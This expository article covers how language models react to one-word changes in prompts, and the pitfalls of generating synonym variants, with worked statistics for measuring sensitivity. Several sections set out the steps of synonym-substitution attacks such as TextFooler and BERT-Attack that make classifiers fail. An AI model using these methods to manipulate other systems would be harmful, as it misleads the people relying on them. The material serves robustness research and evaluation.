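# Over-sensitivity of language models to one-word changes in prompts, and black-box search for robust wordings

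## What over-sensitivity to a single word means

A prompt is the text given to a large language model for one query, and the model produces more text in response. A model is over-sensitive when it gives different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. The smallest edit that can expose this fault is replacing one word with another of similar meaning. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Unveiling the Lexical Sensitivity of LLMs* that such a replacement in an instruction can change a model's accuracy by several percentage points.

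### The parts of a prompt

Zhan and colleagues divide a prompt into four parts: the task description, which gives the instruction; a few solved examples, which only some prompts include; the item, which is the sentence or question to work on; and a list of allowed answers. In a prompt for sorting acceptable English sentences from garbled ones, the task description could be "Does this sentence make sense?", the item "The boy ate the apple", and the allowed answers "yes" and "no".

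Replacing "this" with "the" changes the task description to "Does the sentence make sense?" The two prompts are one-word neighbours, meaning that they differ by one word and the writer means the same thing by both. The prompt contains only one sentence to judge, so "the sentence" can hardly refer to anything else, and the right answer to every item is the same under either wording. A model that answers "yes" to an item under one wording and "no" under the other has therefore made at least one mistake. If the model would have given the same answer both times to identical text, the change in wording caused the difference.

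The definition concerns changes in a model's answers, and accuracy doesn't always reflect them. If the new word makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers changed.

Anyone who can send a model text and read its replies can test for this over-sensitivity by running both wordings over the same items and comparing the answers. Most users of a commercial model have only this kind of access, called black-box access. They cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted), its gradients (the slopes used to compute how a small change would shift the output) or its internal states.

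### Rewording the instruction, the item, or everything at once

Studies of "prompt sensitivity" change different parts of the prompt by different amounts. In the strict sense, over-sensitivity to a single word concerns one-word changes to the task description. Every item shares that description, so changing one word can change the model's answers to hundreds of items, even though the items and their correct answers stay the same. *The language of prompting* (2023) found considerable differences in performance after even slight changes in wording or sentence structure. The performance of instruction-tuned models, which are given extra training in following instructions, still varied by more than five points on tasks included in that training.

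Other work rewords the item. *RoParQ* (2025) tests whether models answer a question consistently when the question itself is paraphrased. A careless rewording can change the correct answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence about a running kid in a red hat entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running, since the kid may be a boy. A model is therefore right to change its answer when "girl" replaces "kid" in the conclusion.

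Other studies change many words at once. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used a language model to rewrite entire test items by synonym substitution, then tested 23 models on the rewritten items. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) covers 12,000 instructions with 11 stylistic variants each. Experiments of this size can show how much performance changes overall, but when two texts differ in eight places, comparing their scores cannot show which difference mattered.

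Changes of meaning are also harder to spot in a long rewrite than in a one-word edit. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged whether edited passages were faithful paraphrases. It rejected a change from "often" to "always" when that was the only edit, but when a longer rewrite contained the same change, it called the change minor and approved the rewrite. A reviewer checked 24 pairs of source and rewrite and found that 20 had at least one change in what the text asserted besides the planted one.

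Results from three 2026 studies vary with what each study changed in the prompt. On the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, frontier models scored 97–99% whether they received no added instructions, an expert persona or a constrained format, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). On clinical image tasks, *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement across prompts for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, while the predictions of weaker open models such as LLaVA 1.5 often changed with the wording. In *Brittlebench* (2026), however, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models under "word-level" changes such as typos and altered spacing, and GPT-5, in its minimal thinking mode, showed the largest absolute declines. None of the three studies isolates the swap of one instruction word for a near-synonym,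 so they don't settle whether current models are over-sensitive in the strict sense. They do make it plausible that the strongest models are less sensitive to rephrasing than the two 7-billion-parameter models in the one-word experiment of 2024.

### The opposite fault

Over-stability is the failure to react when the meaning does change. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) note that image classifiers of the time were over-sensitive, since noise too faint for a person to notice could change the label. Reading systems were instead over-stable, and could treat a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. When Jia and Liang appended a misleading sentence of this kind to each paragraph, the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

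This is why low over-sensitivity alone doesn't make a model good. A program that answers "yes" to every prompt has no over-sensitivity. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) found a less extreme case in a dialogue system called DynoNet. They tested systems with "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrases, and "Should-Change" edits, such as turning "install" into "uninstall". None of the edits that harmed the other systems' performance harmed DynoNet's. Further tests with random words showed that this was because DynoNet ignored everything the other speaker said except the names of entities.

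Models can likewise fail to use instructions. For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 sensible, misleading, and irrelevant templates for an entailment task. One irrelevant template was a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock. Models learned the task from a few examples just as fast with irrelevant templates as with sensible ones. Webson and Pavlick judged T0, an instruction-tuned model, to be somewhat too robust, though its most broadly trained version, T0++, did distinguish good instructions from bad ones when given no examples.

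Newer models have the same fault. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people and GPT-4o-mini to rate the morality of short scenarios, with negative numbers for bad acts. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him". Changing "shame" to "shave" moved the average human rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but the model's rating only from −3.9 to −3.82.

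Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tried the same thing on code. They flipped key words in 50 programming problems, such as "max" to "min", and ran the programs that six models wrote against the original tests. A program that still passed had solved the old problem. Only 54% of generations reacted to the flip. Even that figure overstates the models' sensitivity, because a program can also fail the old tests by being broken, and 8–15% of the problems went unsolved before any edit. However, the prompts were often contradictory, because the function name still described the old task. With a neutral name, the median pass rate on the old tests dropped from 46% to 34%.

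### Fickle and obstinate models

A natural remedy for over-sensitivity is to train a model on synonym swaps until it stops reacting to them. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, asked what this does to the opposite fault. They call an over-sensitive model fickle and an over-stable one obstinate, and define both exactly. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for a text $x$ that it handles correctly, and $O(x)$ the true answer. An edited text $x'$ exposes fickleness if

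$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{while} \quad O(x') = O(x),$$

and obstinacy if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{while} \quad O(x') \neq O(x).$$

One study tested two attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, using an entailment dataset (MNLI) and a dataset of possible duplicate questions from Quora (QQP). The first attack looked for synonym swaps that changed the model's answer. The second replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. For BERT on MNLI, SAFER, a training method that randomly substitutes synonyms at every step, cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 37% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 57% to 63%.

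| Training of BERT (attack success, %) | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| SAFER (random synonym swaps) | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| A2T (synonym swaps that fool the model) | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| BAT-Triplet (synonyms and antonyms) | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

Chen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Training against synonyms teaches a model to treat all texts within some distance of the original alike, with distance measured using learned representations of words. An antonym can be closer to the original word than a synonym is, so the model can also stop responding to edits that should change its output.

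The trade-off tends to occur, but not always. A2T, which also trains on synonyms alone, reduced both success rates on QQP. When the edit added or removed a "not" instead of using an antonym, SAFER training made a significant difference on QQP but not on MNLI. Chen and colleagues' method pulls synonym edits towards the original in the model's internal space and pushes antonym edits away. It lowered both rates compared with ordinary training, but improved less on synonyms than SAFER did. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that match images to captions and found that some, such as EVA02-CLIP, were both stable under paraphrase and sensitive to changes in meaning, while the SigLIP family did poorly on both. A low score for one fault is therefore no evidence about the other, so someone testing a prompt has to measure both. It is less certain how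 far the BERT figures apply to instructions, because Chen and colleagues edited only items.

### From attacks on classifiers to searches over prompts

The usual way of finding influential words comes from research on attacks. Jin and colleagues built TextFooler to make text classifiers fail under black-box access, which in their version includes the classifier's confidence scores as well as its answers. The program first deletes each word of an item in turn. If $F_Y(X)$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label $Y$ for text $X$, the importance of word $w_i$ is

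$$I(w_i) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}),$$

the confidence lost when that word goes, with an extra term if the deletion already flips the label. TextFooler then drops very common words like "the" and works down the ranking. For each word it collects up to 50 near neighbours in a table of word vectors, and discards those with a different part of speech or those that shift the meaning of the whole sentence too far. If any survivor changes the label, the program keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it inserts the word that hurts confidence most and moves on.

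On film reviews, this attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about 17% of the words. When the same share of words was chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop depended on the ranking. In a sample of reviews altered to attack a different classifier, human labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time.

Later searches over prompts used the same two steps to improve accuracy. COPLE, the search method of Zhan and colleagues, ranks the words of a task description by the effect of deleting each one, then tries substitutes and keeps those that raise accuracy. Each trial takes more computation than in an attack on a single review, where only one label has to flip, because a new instruction must be tested on a whole batch of solved examples, known as a proxy set.

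### A higher score or a steadier one

A "better" prompt can mean two things. Write $A(p)$ for the accuracy of prompt $p$ and $N(p)$ for the rewordings of it that someone has tested. One goal is to make $A(p)$ as high as possible, and this is what COPLE does. The other is a robust prompt, which scores well and whose rewordings score well too. A common way to check is the worst-case accuracy,

$$\min_{q \,\in\, \{p\} \cup N(p)} A(q),$$

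the lowest figure among the prompt and its tested rewordings. TARE, a later method, searches for prompts of this robust kind.

Suppose prompt A scores 82% and its one-word variants score between 61% and 80%, while prompt B scores 79% and none of its variants scores below 76%. A is the better choice for a company that will always send the same string to the same model, if the 82% was measured on enough test items. B is safer if colleagues will edit the instruction or every user will phrase it differently.

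The distinction also affects what readers can conclude from a published score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst prompt scored 9.38%. Someone who reported only the best prompt would give the model a score of about 55%. That score is accurate for that wording, but readers could infer little from it about how the model handles the task when other people describe it.

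A prompt can also look robust for the reason DynoNet did. If the model infers the task from the solved examples or the allowed answers, every rewording of the instruction will score the same, and so will an instruction for some other task. An easy way to check for this is to swap in a question from another task, such as "Is this a sports news?", as Webson and Pavlick did.

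## Making one-word variants that keep the meaning

A one-word variant can reveal over-sensitivity only if it means the same as the original, and automatic substitution doesn't guarantee that. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marks students' answers and found that, of the edits tried, automatic synonym substitution hurt the model's reliability most. But in two cases where the model wrongly failed an edited answer, the substitution had changed the meaning or broken the grammar.

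Making good variants means generating candidates, which a program can do in seconds, and then throwing out the bad ones, which is harder.

### Filling a blank

Zhan and colleagues generated their neighbours with RoBERTa, a masked language model, which predicts the words that could fill a blank. They blanked out each word of the task description in turn and took RoBERTa's ten most likely fillers. The method needs no dictionary and works on any word, including "are" and "about", which have few thesaurus entries. The fillers also tend to fit the grammar, because RoBERTa bases its predictions on the words on both sides of the blank.

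The drawback is visible in the formula. For a task description with words $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the model gives each possible filler $w$ at position $i$ the probability

$$p(w \mid d_1, \dots, d_{i-1}, \_\_\_, d_{i+1}, \dots, d_n).$$

The probability measures how well a word fits the blank, without reference to the original word $d_i$, and many words with different meanings can fit the same blank. For example, "positive" and "negative" both fit "Is the sentiment of this review ___?", but replacing the first with the second reverses the correct answer to every item.

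Zhan and colleagues' formal definition limits how far a substitute may differ from the original word, but their procedure picks candidates by probability alone. One of their variants changed "multiple choice questions" to "some choice questions". A person taking the test would probably cope, but the new wording no longer names the question format.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how often fillers are synonyms. They took words that an attack had replaced in news items, used BERT to generate 30 fillers for each, and looked these up in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. On average, the 30 fillers included 0.08 synonyms that matched the word's sense in the text, or about one for every twelve lists. They also included 0.36 synonyms that matched a different sense of the word, and 0.06 antonyms. Almost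 29 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute, and nobody rated the leftover words by hand, so the true number of usable fillers may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for most fillers to be usable.

A variant of the method leaves the original word in place and asks the model to predict it anyway. This raised the average only to 0.14.

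### Nearest words and thesauruses

TextFooler takes its candidates from a word embedding, a table that represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. The embedding's makers adjusted it to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, Chiang and Lee found no antonyms and an average of only 0.22 synonyms with the right sense, though this was more than they found among BERT's fillers.

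Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so its different senses get mixed up. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied TextFooler to prompts, and "calculate the answer" became "calculate the address". As verbs, "answer" and "address" are close, since a speaker can answer or address a question, but the noun "address" doesn't mean a solution.

WordNet groups a word's synonyms by sense. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) used it to replace 10% of the words in parts of prompts, turning "a sentiment classification agent" into "a sentiment analysis agent". But a program that pools the synonyms of every sense loses this separation. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that works this way, and found that 20% used the right sense and 75% a wrong one. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" keeps the meaning, but WordNet also lists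 "urge", from the sense of pushing for something. Someone working on a single instruction can avoid this error by choosing the sense by hand.

### Asking a language model

A large language model can consider both a word and its sentence when suggesting replacements. *Conceptizer* (2026) gives two models a sentence with one word marked, along with that word's part of speech, and asks for up to 15 single words that could replace it there, closest first. It requests loose near-synonyms as well as close ones because a third model filters the list afterwards. A model may return an empty list if nothing fits.

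*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025), a study of image generators, used a simpler request, which was to replace one noun, adjective or verb in a title with a synonym and leave the rest unchanged. The researchers then screened every result by hand.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* required the model to return the new text with a list of its changes, pairing each original word with its substitute. Reviewers can use this list to find the substitutions quickly, but it may be incomplete. Comparing the two texts word by word with a program is safer, and also confirms that only one word differs.

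Language models still make mistakes when choosing synonyms. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to supply synonyms for verbs and adjectives in grading prompts, with instructions to keep the part of speech and the meaning. Changing "evaluate" to "assess" was harmless, but "follow" became "adhere", which needs "to" before its object, so a direct swap breaks the grammar.

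### Specialist vocabularies and technical terms

In medicine, everyday synonyms are often too vague, and the proper equivalents are rare in ordinary text. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used BioSyn, a tool that matches different names for the same medical concept. For each medical term in an exam question, the program retrieved candidates from BioSyn and inserted the one with the most similar vector. This replaced "fever" with "pyrexia", an exact synonym that a general model might not rank highly. It also replaced "auscultation" with "stethoscope", which changes the meaning of the question, because auscultation is the act of listening to the body and a stethoscope is the instrument used for it.

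The opposite mistake is to replace a technical term with ordinary synonyms. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* rewrote a question that asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". This loses the name of Maslow's theory, even though each new word is a reasonable synonym for the old one. One of the wrong options, "Expectancy-value", is also the name of a theory, and it became "Anticipation-benefit".

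A student who knows the theory could probably still work out the answer, but the original item tested whether they recognised the theory's name, and the new one tests whether they can decode a paraphrase. A model that gets only the original right may rely on familiar wording, but this result doesn't show that it mishandles two texts with the same meaning. The instructions told the rewriting model to preserve specialist terms, but the study describes no human check that it did.

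### One instruction sorted by hand

The instruction "Does this sentence make sense?" has five words, so ten fillers for each would give fifty candidates. The table sorts some candidates that a program might propose.

| Word replaced | Same meaning | Changed meaning | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does | none | "Should" | "Do" |
| this | "the" | "another" | "these" |
| sentence | "statement" (for some items) | "conviction" | "sentences" |
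| make | none | "lack" | "makes" |
| sense | none | "trouble" | "sensible" |

"Make sense" is a fixed expression, so neither of its words has a good one-word substitute. "Conviction" is a synonym of "sentence" only in the legal sense. Whether "statement" can replace "sentence" depends on the items. If some of them are questions, "statement" doesn't describe them, and a careful reader might answer "no" for that reason.

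"Does this sentence lack sense?" is the most dangerous candidate because it is grammatical and differs by only one word, but it reverses every correct answer. If the experimenter kept the old answer key, the score of a model that understood the new question perfectly would collapse, and the result would look like extreme over-sensitivity. Only "the" is clearly acceptable. Longer instructions allow more acceptable variants, but a program that reports dozens for a short instruction has almost certainly kept some bad ones.

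### Similarity scores and cut-offs

Most automatic pipelines filter candidates by a similarity score. A program turns the two words or the two sentences into vectors $u$ and $v$ and computes the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower the further they diverge. It keeps the candidate if the score reaches a cut-off.

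For TextFooler, Zhu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between the old and new word, and at least 0.84 between the old and new prompt. For BERT-Attack, which uses a masked language model to propose replacement words, they required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. They computed sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector. These thresholds are hard to interpret without knowing the similarity formula. For instance, TextFooler's original sentence threshold of 0.841 is based on the angle between the two vectors and corresponds to a cosine of 0.878.

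TextFooler produced "Calculate the address" under these limits. Zhu and colleagues also showed five raters 100 altered prompts with their originals, and report that the raters found at least 85% acceptable. That figure covers typos and translated prompts as well as word swaps. The raters rejected a prompt that told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" instead of choosing between them, but accepted one that asked it to resolve a mathematical "answer" instead of a "question".

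A high sentence-similarity score is weak evidence that a swap kept the meaning, because most of the sentence hasn't changed. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news items and compared the text around each swap before and after the change. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and the scores of good and bad swaps overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. Other sentence encoders gave similar results.

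Word scores miss different errors. On a scale where a perfect filter gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5, the score from TextFooler's embedding got 0.98 for telling right-sense synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 for telling them from wrong-sense synonyms. It got 0.43, worse than chance, for telling them from other forms of the original word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". A stricter cut-off therefore tends to favour swaps that break the grammar. Alkaeed adds that in medicine such scores can miss a negation or a change in disease stage.

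Zhan and colleagues measured similarity only after optimising their prompts and did not use it as a filter. The optimised prompts, some very oddly worded, had average sentence similarities of 0.77 and 0.79 to the originals on two models. They took these averages and a second similarity measure as a sign that the meaning was well preserved. Both averages are below the sentence-similarity cut-offs in *PromptRobust*, and even those cut-offs allowed "calculate the address".

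### How often published swaps kept the meaning

The most direct evidence on such swaps is *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which estimates that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks it analysed changed the meaning of the text.

They trained BERT to sort news items by topic (AG News) and to classify Yelp reviews, then ran four attacks on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. BERT-Attack and BAE took replacement words from a masked language model, TextFooler used nearest neighbours in a word-embedding space, and PWWS used WordNet.

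For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 pairs of original and replacement words shown without context, and another 100 shown within a short stretch of text. They rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Source of candidates | Average rating, in context | Swaps rated above 5, in context |
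|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | nearest words | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | fillers | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | fillers | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE came last, although it had the strictest sentence-similarity cut-off of the four (a cosine of 0.936). PWWS scored nearly as well as TextFooler when raters saw only the two words (3.83 against 3.88), but much worse when they saw the words in context, as one would expect of synonyms that have the wrong sense for the sentence.

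The step from these ratings to 96–99% is a calculation. An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every swap in it was. If a share $q$ of swaps is valid and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is roughly

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

A TextFooler attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, about 6% if it changes two, and about 1% if it changes three. Averaged over all of each method's attacks, the estimated chance is around 4% for TextFooler and around 1% for BAE. The formula wrongly treats the swaps as independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimates too high.

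For one-word neighbours, the figures in the table are therefore more relevant than the headline. Raters failed to clearly accept 76% to 97% of single swaps. The rate may be lower for a fresh list of candidates, because these swaps came from searches for words that would fool BERT. All four attacks favoured substitutes with low similarity scores. TextFooler's replacement words in the news items also tended to be rare, with a median count of 18 in the training data, against 736 for the words they replaced. The same bias arises when a researcher generates many neighbours of a prompt and reports those that changed the accuracy most.

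The ratings are consistent with the 92% label agreement that Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler, because a clumsy swap can spoil a sentence and still leave it obvious that the reviewer hated the film.

Hauser and colleagues then tightened the limits on TextFooler. TextFooler had compared each new version of a text only with the previous version, so a series of small changes could carry the text far from the original. They made the program compare every version with the original text, then raised the cut-offs.

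| Minimum similarity (word / sentence) | Attack success, AG News | Attack success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.88, against the previous version | 85% | 90% |
| 0.5 / 0.88, against the original | 25% | 49% |
| 0.7 / 0.85, against the original | 23% | 43% |
| 0.7 / 0.90, against the original | 12% | 25% |
| 0.8 / 0.90, against the original | 8% | 11% |

The correct comparison alone removed most of the successes on AG News and nearly half on Yelp. For BAE, adding a word-similarity cut-off of just 0.5 reduced success from 14% to 0.3% on AG News, because hardly any of its fillers were also similar to the original word. Some of these drops may reflect a smaller choice of words, since strict limits also exclude good substitutes. Some attacks still succeeded under the strictest setting, so BERT was not completely robust.

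Raters were much more likely to accept swaps with high word and sentence similarity scores, so these scores are useful for deciding which candidates to read first. A high score does not guarantee that a swap is good.

### An acceptance procedure

The first step, before generating any candidates, is to list the terms that must not change. For an instruction, these include the allowed answers, technical terms, names of formats such as "multiple choice", and fixed expressions. They also include words that affect the logic, such as "not", "always" and "greater than". *Brittlebench* checked whether its typos and other small edits had damaged questions, and the few failures involved words and symbols of this kind. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* removes protected keywords from the pool before asking a model for synonyms. This is safer than asking the model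 to leave them unchanged, which did not prevent it from altering "hierarchy of needs".

The next step is a grammar check, which software can start but not finish. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no errors, and made an average of 4.37 verb forms in each incorrect. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence. Someone therefore has to read the variants, but a single instruction rarely has more than a few dozen.

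The last step is to ask human raters whether the correct answer would stay the same. *Brittlebench* uses this test: an edit preserves meaning if the expected answer doesn't change and no information needed to reach it is lost. Three experts first judged whether edits failed this test and, if so, how, and they agreed in 89% of cases. GPT-5, used as a judge, matched the human verdicts 94% of the time, so a model can help with the first sorting. It found only five failures in 2,400 edited questions, but these edits were typos, deleted small words, and split or merged words, so we can't assume the same rate for synonyms. The failure rate depends heavily on how the variants are made. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), human raters found that only 60% to 73% of prompts rewritten to resemble the English of second-language speakers kept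 their core content.

An instruction applies to every item, so raters need to see sample items as well as the two wordings. Otherwise they won't notice that "statement" is wrong when the item is a question. They should also judge whether a competent writer would use the new wording. Only this check catches variants like "Some choice questions" and "Ladder of necessities", which leave the correct option unchanged.

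Raters also misjudge whether a change keeps the meaning. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers said that replacing "good" with "bad" kept the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. The team then added an example and a note to the instructions, and included test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance" to catch careless workers. *Brittlebench* included deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, so that raters would use the whole scale.

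The raters should finish before anyone runs the model on the variants. Otherwise, knowing the results could lead them to reject a wording because its score was inconvenient, or accept one because its result was dramatic. Researchers can drop variants on which the raters disagree, since new candidates are easy to generate.

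## Measuring how much one word changes the results

Once raters have accepted a set of variants, researchers run the original instruction and each variant on the same items and record every answer. They can summarise these answers in several ways, and the choice of summary can affect which change of wording appears to matter most. In the invented data below, a model answers ten multiple-choice questions under an original instruction and three one-word variants. Wrong answers are in bold.

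| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | D | A | B | |
| Original | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | **A** | **C** | **D** | 70% |
| Variant 1 | A | C | B | D | A | **C** | **A** | D | A | **C** | 70% |
| Variant 2 | A | C | B | **B** | A | B | **A** | **A** | **C** | **D** | 50% |
| Variant 3 | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | D | A | **D** | 90% |

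### The spread of accuracy

The simplest summary is the range, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. Here it is 40 points. The worst-case accuracy is 50%, from variant 2.

The standard deviation uses all the wordings instead of only the two extremes. For $k$ wordings $p_1, \dots, p_k$ with mean accuracy $\bar{A}$, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(A(p_j) - \bar{A}\right)^2}.$$

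The mean accuracy in the table is 70%. The four accuracies differ from it by 0, 0, −20 and 20 points, so $s$ is about 16 points.

Adding more variants can only widen the range and lower the worst-case accuracy. A study that tests ninety variants will therefore usually report a larger range than one that tests nine, even if the two models are equally sensitive. The standard deviation does not tend to grow in this way. To compare ranges across studies, readers need to know how many wordings each study tested.

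A stricter worst-case measure is the share of questions that the model gets right under every wording. The model does this only for questions 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the share is 40%, lower than the accuracy of any single wording. This is the relevant measure when many people will phrase the same instruction in their own way and even one failure would be serious.

### Changed answers behind a level score

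Variant 1 scores 70%, the same as the original, but half of its answers are different. The answers to questions 6 and 7 change from right to wrong, the answers to questions 8 and 9 change from wrong to right, and the answer to question 10 changes from one wrong answer to another. If these were ten applicants instead of ten questions, changing one word would change the decision for five of them.

The flip rate counts such changes. If $f(p, x_i)$ is the model's answer to item $x_i$ under prompt $p$, the flip rate between prompts $p$ and $q$ over $n$ items is

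$$F(p, q) = \frac{1}{n} \, \#\{\, i : f(p, x_i) \neq f(q, x_i) \,\}.$$

Write $b$ for the number of items that the new wording breaks, $c$ for the number it repairs, and $w$ for the number that move between two wrong answers. Then

$$A(q) - A(p) = \frac{c - b}{n}, \qquad F(p, q) = \frac{b + c + w}{n}.$$

Broken and repaired items cancel out in the change in accuracy but both add to the flip rate, so the flip rate is always at least as large. When a study reports only accuracies, readers can still work out the smallest share of answers that must have changed.

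In the table, variant 1 flips 50% of the answers without changing accuracy, while variant 2 flips 20% and changes accuracy by 20 points. Which variant is more disruptive therefore depends on whether they are ranked by change in accuracy or by flips.

This also happens with real models. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool for making small edits to prompts and gives early results on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. One edit swaps easily confused words in the question but leaves the answer options unchanged. The net change in accuracy was close to zero for every model, but each model changed around fifty answers. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) found a similar result with edits to logic problems. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the open models it tested, so the study also counted flips. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, still changed some of its answers on a hard set of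 law-school logic problems, but was very stable on an easier set.

A flip rate needs a baseline, because some models give different answers when they receive exactly the same text twice.

### McNemar's test for paired answers

McNemar's test, from 1947, assesses whether a difference in accuracy between two wordings could be due to chance. It is suitable here because both wordings are run on the same items. The test compares only $b$ and $c$, the counts of items answered correctly under just one of the wordings, because items with the same result under both don't affect the difference in accuracy.

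If neither wording is really better, each item whose correctness changed was as likely to break as to be repaired, like a fair coin. The test asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With many changed items, the usual statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c},$$

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With few changed items, it is better to compute the coin-toss probability directly. Variant 2 broke two items and repaired none. Two tosses of a coin come out the same half the time, so the drop of 20 points is no evidence that variant 2 is worse.

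The next table shows three invented results on 1,000 items.

| Broken | Repaired | Change in accuracy | Items whose correctness changed | $\chi^2$ | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | −4 points | 8% | 20 | below 0.001 |
| 220 | 180 | −4 points | 40% | 4 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 points | 40% | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same drop in accuracy, but the evidence is much stronger in the first, where few items changed and most of those went from right to wrong. In the third row, the wording changed whether the model was right on 400 items, but the result of McNemar's test is not significant. The test detects only a net gain or loss, so it can't show that a model is insensitive to a word. Many items may have flipped between right and wrong in a study that reports "no significant difference".

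*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues applied the test in 2024 to matched pairs of reasoning problems. The two problems in each pair had the same logic but different names, entities or quantifiers, and the models' performance shifted in predictable ways.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

Someone choosing between models may care more about their ranking than their scores. A new wording can change which model ranks first even when the average score stays the same, and it can also lower every score without affecting the ranking.

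Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, compares two rankings pair by pair. For $m$ models, let $C$ be the number of pairs that keep their order under the new wording and $D$ the number that swap. Then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{m(m-1)/2},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose four models score 82%, 79%, 74% and 60% with one wording, and 75%, 77%, 70% and 58% with another. All four scores fell, but only the top two models swapped places. Five of the six pairs kept their order, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

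*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 2024 comparison by Mizrahi and colleagues in which paraphrasing the instruction changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. The comparison covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances. Tran cites a finding from *Brittlebench* that a single edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. That figure doesn't show how far apart the two models' scores were, and if they differed by only half a point, almost any change could reverse the ranking.

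### One word of the instruction

In the small experiment that gave this subject its name, Zhan and colleagues used two task descriptions from lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models. "Does this sentence make sense?" introduced the items of CoLA, a set of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about {task}" introduced MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of the MMLU exam, with "{task}" replaced by the name of a subject such as abstract algebra.

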